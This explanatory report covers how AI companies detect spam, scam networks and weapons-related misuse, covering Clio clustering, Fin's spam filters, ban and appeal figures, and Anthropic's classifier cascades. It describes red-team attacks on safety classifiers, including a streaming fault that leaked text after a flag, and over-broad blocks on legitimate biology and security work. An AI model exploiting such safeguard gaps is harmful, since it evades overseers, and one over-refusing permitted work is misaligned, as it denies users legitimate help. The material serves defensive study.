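A model-based check for junk should normally finish before the main model starts, because running them in parallel saves no time that matters and the service may still pay for the reply. It is more reasonable to check for spam that users request while the reply is being generated. A florist asking for a marketing email then doesn't have to wait, and one more such email does little harm if the check catches it late. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes several classifiers running at once while the conversation continues. Anthropic takes action against accounts separately.

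### Clio: grouping conversations by meaning

In December 2024, Anthropic published a method for finding patterns across many conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that lets analysts see what people use Claude for without reading the conversations themselves. It has five steps:

1. A model summarises aspects of each conversation, such as its topic or the task the user wanted done. Ordinary code records simpler facts, such as the number of turns.
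2. The system converts one of these summaries into an embedding, the list of numbers that Ash's crisis classifier also uses to represent meaning. A method called k-means then sorts the embeddings into groups. It assigns each one to the nearest of a chosen number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
3. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and a summary.
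4. The system arranges thousands of small groups under broader headings.
5. Analysts explore the groups on a map or in a tree, where they can look for unusual size, growth or refusal rates.

The second step makes the method useful against reworded spam. "List keywords for cheap flights" and "What would someone type to find a bargain airfare?" share almost no words, but their embeddings should be close together.

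One large group contained requests from many accounts for search engine keywords on the same topic. Such keywords can help a web page rank higher in search results, and many honest businesses ask for them. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were automated and coordinated, and removed them. Clio also revealed accounts reselling access to Claude, and a network that used an identical complex prompt for sexual role-play. Anthropic generally doesn't ban people for one sexually explicit request, and it removed that network because of the coordination.

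When Anthropic uses Clio to study general usage, Clio leaves private details out of its summaries, discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and uses a model to remove any group description that still contains private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies how to extract private information from Clio's output, gives a group of fewer than 50 chats as an example of one small enough to discard.

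For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. With the minimum in place, a ring of five spam accounts would disappear from the results, and staff can't ban a ring of any size without knowing which accounts are in it. But innocent people who end up in a suspicious group also lose some privacy.

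Tamkin and colleagues give no recall or false-positive rate for spam. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio put 94% in the right topic category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This shows that it can sort conversations by subject, but that is only part of detecting spam. Legitimate conversations can also form a large, tight group, as they would if a thousand students asked about the same essay question on the same evening.

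For this reason, Anthropic did not ban accounts automatically based on Clio's groups; designated staff reviewed the suspicious ones first. Clio is also poor at finding rare behaviour and can't prove that a kind of abuse is absent. But a run on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, or just under 0.05 cents each, so a company could run it regularly and have its investigators focus on the few suspicious groups.

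The same method can find mistakes in other checks. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for groups where the ratings disagreed with Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and job applications, possibly because these contain so much personal information. Spam checks could also wrongly flag jobseekers, since sending out fifty versions of the same cover letter somewhat resembles spamming.

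### How the companies find scam networks

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) reports that investigators used Clio and classifiers to find and ban accounts. In one case, described by Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025), scammers posed as hiring managers, mainly in Eastern Europe. They asked Claude to rewrite their clumsy English to sound like a native speaker's. Language learners ask for the same thing every day, so the request alone was weak evidence of a scam.

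A much larger case from April 2026 was just as hard to detect from a single conversation. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps and told users that everyone on them was human. In two weeks, Anthropic found over 4,700 AI personas that had talked to at least 25,000 people. Users paid to keep sending messages, and the studio hired real people for video calls to make the apps seem genuine.

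Claude wrote about 2.36 million of the messages, roughly 500 per persona. That is about 36 a day for each persona, which is normal for someone who chats a lot. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and neither the payments nor the deception was visible in any single exchange. Most of the accounts were connected to networks that resell access to AI models. Anthropic often catches such accounts through its general checks for account abuse, so account signals may help detect spam when the text shows little sign of it.

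OpenAI has sometimes learned of a network from outside its service. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a group, probably in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write text messages and sent them in bulk to American phone numbers. One message reached an OpenAI investigator. The messages led to WhatsApp groups where about half a dozen accounts discussed investments. The scammers had written every part of the discussion and translated it from Chinese in a single block.

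The investigation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a lead from WhatsApp. Sharing leads makes sense because an AI company may see only a request to translate a friendly message, while a messaging company can see that message go out to strangers. OpenAI banned the accounts and shared further signals with other companies and the authorities. The network may have contacted hundreds of targets. Some of the people using the accounts may also have been victims, since conversations mentioned debts, detention and attempts to escape.

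Sometimes the request itself reveals the spammer. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts that asked for large batches of short comments in a casual tone, with strict character limits. Accounts on X that were likely fake then posted comments from the operation. Few people need so many casual opinions for their own use, so a classifier would have a fair chance of catching such a request from one conversation.

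However, a check that looks only for scam text would make many mistakes. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it for fraud. At the upper ratio, if the check flagged both uses equally, three out of four flags would be wrong. Many of the people wrongly flagged would be potential victims who had pasted in a suspicious message to ask whether it was safe.

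Bans don't necessarily end an operation. OpenAI found that large scam centres often start again with small changes. It also found that some told ChatGPT to leave out long dashes so their messages would look less like AI writing. When Anthropic banned one pool of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time. Neither company's reports can show what share of networks it finds, because they describe only the ones it caught.

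### Fin: two filters and a spam folder

In *Deploy Fin AI Agent over email*, Intercom's guide for businesses, Sher describes two spam filters that run before Fin, a customer service assistant, replies to an email. An ordinary email filter first checks every message for hidden links, malware, phishing and forged sender addresses, and blocks any message whose spam score is above a threshold. A model then decides whether the email is spam, and businesses can describe in their own words what it should treat as spam. A few extra seconds hardly matter in email, so there is little reason to run the checks in parallel.

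Fin used to close spam conversations silently. According to Intercom's *Spam Folder & Spam Guidance* (2026), flagged emails have gone to a separate view since June 2026, with a short note on why Fin flagged them. Staff can click "Not spam" to return an email to the normal inbox. If a real customer writes again in the same thread, Fin re-evaluates the conversation and can clear the flag itself.

The automatic re-check is useful, but it depends on the customer writing again. Someone asking about a faulty kettle probably will, but a patient who emails a clinic about a new rash may take the silence to mean nobody is worried, and not write again.

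Staff therefore still have to check the folder. If a clinic receives 300 spam emails a day and reading each note takes three seconds, that is 15 minutes of work, which seems well worth it. Emails in Fin's spam folder don't count towards reporting, so the clinic can't rely on its usual statistics to spot a problem. Its average response time could look excellent even if several patients never get a reply.

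Who can open the folder also matters. Babenko's *Manage spam in the Inbox* describes a similar pair of filters in the support software Featurebase, where staff with limited access can't see emails stopped by the first filter. At a clinic with that set-up, a receptionist might be unable to find the missing email when a patient calls.

Fin can be set to ignore any email that fails DMARC, a standard test of whether a message comes from the domain it claims. This protects against fraud, but some honest senders also fail the test because their email is badly configured. Their messages stay unassigned until a person or a separate rule passes them to staff, so a business that turns the setting on should also create that rule.

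Sher gives no error rates for either filter, but older complaints show how mistakes can concentrate on particular people. In *SPAM filter adjustment* (2024), a business reported that Intercom kept flagging the same clients even after staff had marked their emails "Not spam" several times. Another wrote in *There isn't an option on inbox rules* (2022) that the filter had caught every enquiry from its website form. Messages from a form share a sender and a layout, so a filter that misjudges one may well misjudge them all. A filter with an overall false-positive rate of only 0.5% could still flag every new customer who used the form.

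### A lost email and a lost account

If an email is wrongly filtered, someone misses one answer and staff can still recover the email, but a person whose account is wrongly banned can lose their conversation history, unfinished work and a tool they may need for their job. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, people whose consumer accounts are banned under its usage policy can still log in to export their data, and they can appeal through a form, which reduces the harm slightly.

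Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives 690,000 for the first half of 2025. These figures cover all kinds of violation, so it is unclear how many of the bans were for spam or fake accounts.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or 0.37% of the bans in that period. That percentage understates the risk to real people if most of the banned accounts were fake, because someone who runs thousands of disposable accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. About 11% of those who appealed got their accounts back, and others may have been wrongly banned but given up without appealing.

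A ban can also harm the victim of a crime. Anthropic reports that services reselling access to Claude often use credentials stolen from legitimate companies. A classifier that flags this traffic as abusive is correct, but closing the account would cut off the company too. Replacing the stolen credentials would stop the abuse and let the company keep using its account.

In doubtful cases, a service can slow an account down or ask for more evidence before closing it. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when its systems detect signs of resale or access from an unsupported country, and it bans the accounts of users who don't. This is much better for an honest user than an immediate ban, though it still shuts out people who have no suitable documents or don't want to give them to an AI company.

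## Anthropic's classifiers: a cheap check on everything, a costly one on a few

Many spam checks can run after a conversation ends, but Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons have to run during it, because nobody can take back a dangerous answer once a user has copied it. They check every conversation, including harmless ones, so even a little extra computation or a low error rate adds up. Anthropic has published both figures for two generations of the system, in more detail than other companies have for their general safety checks.

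### The 2025 system

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first generation of Anthropic's classifiers. Their rules came from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The chemistry constitution allows explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, and forbids help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals.

A language model wrote questions covering the whole list, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team translated and paraphrased these examples to make them more varied, then trained the classifiers on them. To block something new, Anthropic could edit the list and generate more examples instead of collecting and labelling real conversations. Without the allowed half of the list, the classifiers would have blocked many more harmless requests.

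One classifier checked the user's input, and the other checked the reply as it streamed, without seeing the user's message. At each token, the second classifier estimated how likely the full reply was to be harmful and stopped the stream if the estimate passed a threshold.

The first prototype, which Anthropic had tuned to resist attack, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a public service. Outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break it. They found a fault in the surrounding code that let them receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply, which is about two and a half seconds of text at 50 tokens a second.

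An improved version, aimed only at chemical weapons, blocked 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the main model alone. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the main model.

The improved version also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, or 19 extra refusals. Because that number is so small, the true increase could be roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points. When the team used the same method with a constitution that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. The choice of what to forbid therefore affected users at least as much as the quality of the classifier.

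### Why the classifier reads both sides

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the second generation. The first change was to have the classifier read the question and answer together, because each can look harmless alone when the combination is not. "Let the second one dry overnight before you mix them" could come from a pottery lesson or from instructions for a weapon, and only the question shows which. A message can also be too vague to judge until the reply shows how the model interpreted it.

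The team therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that evaluates the user's message and the reply together. It checks the message first, then keeps checking as the reply grows. In tests, attackers found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts. But the new classifier took 50% more computation than the old pair, because a larger model now processed every reply.

### A probe inside the main model

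To reduce the cost, Anthropic built a cascade whose first stage is a linear probe. As Claude processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations, which the system normally uses once and discards. The probe multiplies each number by a weight it has learned and adds up the results:

score = weight 1 × activation 1 + weight 2 × activation 2 + … + a constant

A high score means the exchange so far looks harmful. The system averages the score over recent tokens, so a single odd word doesn't trigger it.

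Like PGuard, the probe reuses the main model's calculations, so it needs very little computing, but only whoever runs that model can use it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

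If the averaged score stays below a threshold, the reply continues. If it goes above, the exchange passes to a second classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this task. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the probe gives 2, the classifier gives −3, and the system refuses anything above zero. The final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the user gets the reply. The probe can therefore raise many false alarms without causing many refusals. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to escalating a request to a manager.

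Training the probe was harder than running it because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to judge the exchange partway through. If a harmful reply and a harmless one start with the same sentence, ordinary training would push the probe to give that sentence an intermediate score. The team instead gave the most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so it could classify a harmless opening as harmless and change the classification later. StreamGuard, by contrast, scores an opening by how it is likely to continue.

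The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. It was still useful alongside a classifier, because their scores overlapped less than those of two classifiers. The probe and one classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than two classifiers did together.

### The cost of a cascade

The average cost of a cascade is:

cost = c1 + f × c2

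Here c1 is the compute the first check uses per exchange, f is the share of traffic it flags, and c2 is the compute the second check uses per exchange. Suppose the first check uses 1% as much compute as the main model and flags 5% of exchanges for a second check that uses 25%. The total is 1% + 5% × 25% = 2.25% of the main model's compute, compared with 25% for running the second check on everything.

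When f is small, most of the money goes on the first check. This was a problem in Anthropic's earlier cascade, whose first stage was a language model that cost about a third as much as the second stage and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the first stage costs 1 unit, the total is 1 + 10% × 3 = 1.3 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it, which matches the share in the paper. Replacing the first stage with a probe removed most of the cost, while making the second stage cheaper would have saved little.

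| System | Compute (2025-style pair = 100%) | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues measured the 3.5% against the older pair of classifiers, not the main model. Anthropic puts the extra compute at roughly 1% of the main model's cost for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. A service that spends $1 million on that model would therefore pay about $10,000 for the check.

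The percentage would be higher with a cheaper main model, because the second classifier costs the same whichever model it protects. If the main model cost a fifth as much as Opus 4.0 and the probe flagged the same share of traffic, the check would add about 5%, which is still much less than 23.7%.

The cascade accounts for only part of the savings in compute. Even without a first stage, the newer second-stage classifier would have used a third as much compute as the first exchange classifier, because it has a newer model and more efficient software.

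These figures also measure compute, not delay. If the second classifier took 300 ms and the system held the reply back while it ran, a 5.5% flag rate would add an average of 16.5 ms per reply. However, the whole delay would fall on the flagged replies, which would each take 300 ms longer, and most users would notice nothing.

### One query in 2,000

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic tested the cascade in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the complete system would have refused 0.05% of queries. It would therefore have let through about 99% of the queries the probe flagged, possibly after a delay.

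Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Some of the refused queries may have been real attempts to get help with weapons. The false-positive rate is therefore at most about 0.05%, which is very low for a live service, but the precision, or the share of refusals that were correct, is unknown. At this rate, the system refuses 50 of every 100,000 queries. If one of those 100,000 was a real attempt and the system caught it, the other 49 refusals would be mistakes.

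Anthropic also calls the change from 0.38% to 0.05% an 87% drop, which probably overstates the improvement. The first figure comes from a sample of conversations and the second from queries. If a conversation contains ten queries and each has an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, about 0.5% of conversations would have at least one refusal.

The table gives a fairer comparison. The older pair refused 0.073% of queries with the newer paper's settings, so the final system reduced refusals by about a third. Both intermediate systems refused fewer queries than the final one. The main achievement was to run the check with much less compute while keeping refusals about as rare.

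### What the cascade misses

If the first stage of a cascade misses a harmful exchange, the second stage doesn't check it. Suppose the first stage catches 95% of real violations and the second catches 90% of those it receives. Together they catch 95% × 90% = 85.5%, and even a perfect second stage couldn't raise the total above 95%. Ash's two-stage crisis check is limited in the same way.

A company can lower the first check's threshold to catch more, but the second check then has to review more exchanges. If the first check in the earlier example flagged 20% of exchanges instead of 5%, the total compute for both checks would rise from 2.25% to 6% of the main model's. That may be worthwhile to raise the maximum share of harmful exchanges the system can catch when a single miss could be catastrophic.

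The shadow deployment can't show how many violations the system missed, because nobody knows how many the traffic contained. To check for misses, Anthropic relied on red-team testers, who spent about 1,736 hours and made 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability. No single method got answers to all eight target questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model.

At the older system's rate, the testers would have found about four. Even at that rate, they would find one or none by chance about one time in nine, so the evidence that the new system is more secure is weaker than the evidence that it uses less compute. The result does suggest that the reduction in compute didn't make the system less secure.

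Anthropic has since added a check that runs after each reply. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation it has just had. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, and its priority for human review. The check takes little compute because the system reuses its stored processing of the conversation and only has to process the instruction and generate a few tokens.

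On Claude Fable 5, the self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The first two figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which may also miss violations, so they aren't recall figures for real violations. The false-positive rate is reasonable for choosing which conversations to examine more closely, but would be far too high for blocking. Zhang and colleagues report that the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed, though it can't stop the reply it assesses.

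Even accurate classifiers can miss misuse that is spread over many requests, as spam networks do. For businesses whose data Anthropic doesn't keep, the company has a separate tool that looks for such patterns while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the tool entered public beta in November.

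A check also misses everything while it is switched off. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the contractors' chats went without these filters for 11 months. Those chats weren't ordinary consumer traffic, but the same thing could happen in a consumer service, and excellent error rates in a test wouldn't reveal it. Regular test messages would probably have exposed the problem within a day.

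### Why other checks can't assume 0.05%

The low refusal rate depends on the classifiers' narrow target. Very few people ask Claude about anything close to making a nerve agent, so the classifiers can let almost all traffic through. A health assistant, however, gets medical questions all day, and many of the dangerous ones look much like the harmless ones.

Crisis checks have a similar problem. Anthropic's refusal rate happens to equal OpenAI's estimate of the share of ChatGPT messages that show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A crisis check that flagged only that share of messages would have to raise no false alarms to catch every real case. A check with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 21 times as many messages.

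The low cost would transfer to medical checks better than the low refusal rate. If 10% of a general chatbot's messages concerned health and the first stage passed all of them to the second, the checks in the earlier example would cost 1% + 10% × 25% = 3.5% of the main model's cost. A medical check that looks for missing warnings might need a second stage as capable as the main model, raising the total to 11%. Many health services could afford that. A health-only service would save much less, because its first stage might have to pass on most messages.

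### What Anthropic blocks now

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it deliberately widened its safeguards to block almost all biology queries, because the model could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal". In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator thezvi called the range of biology questions that triggered them "sometimes comically" broad.

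In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In tests with the new classifier, the system moved about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model. People should now see far fewer switches when they ask about symptoms, lab results or school biology.

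An 85% cut could mean a fall from 1,000 switches to 150 or from 100,000 to 15,000. Anthropic hasn't said how many of the remaining switches are mistakes, so we can't directly compare the cut with the 0.05% from the shadow deployment.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists what the classifiers cover on Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2:

| Area | What happens to a blocked request |
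|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as building malware | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Much dual-use biology, including virology, toxicology and drug design | Opus 5 answers |
| A narrow set of tasks in developing advanced language models | Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | No model answers |

Dual-use requests are those that could serve a good or a harmful purpose. The list doesn't include suicide or the quality of medical advice, so a check that runs on every request to Fable may still not protect someone asking which painkiller to take.

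Professional biologists are probably the largest group of honest users who lose access, and Anthropic advises against using Fable for biology research or drug development. Their requests can be very hard to tell from dangerous ones. Anthropic's example is captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

Security workers have similar trouble. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* lists bug reports from developers, including one about editing a CV for a security job. In another, a developer asked Anthropic to allow work on lab management systems that had nothing to do with research. These reports don't measure how common such blocks are, but they suggest that a technical subject can trigger a check even when the task is routine.

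Not all of these blocks count as false positives by Anthropic's definition. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as blocked requests that the classifier is not intended to block. Anthropic also deliberately blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless. For Fable 5.1, it widened this margin in cybersecurity while reporting fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. The false-positive rate could therefore fall even as the classifier blocks more requests from honest users. Anthropic also notes that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards are more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

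After a block switches the app from Fable to Opus, it stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. If the user does, the same check may fire again because the original request is still in the conversation. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message, which often helps, but a user who doesn't know that may lose access to Fable for the whole conversation.

Anthropic offers vetted life scientists a way to avoid the blocks. They can apply to use Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. This should help established laboratories, whose identity and purpose are fairly easy to verify, but students and independent researchers may find it harder to qualify, even if their questions are just as harmless.
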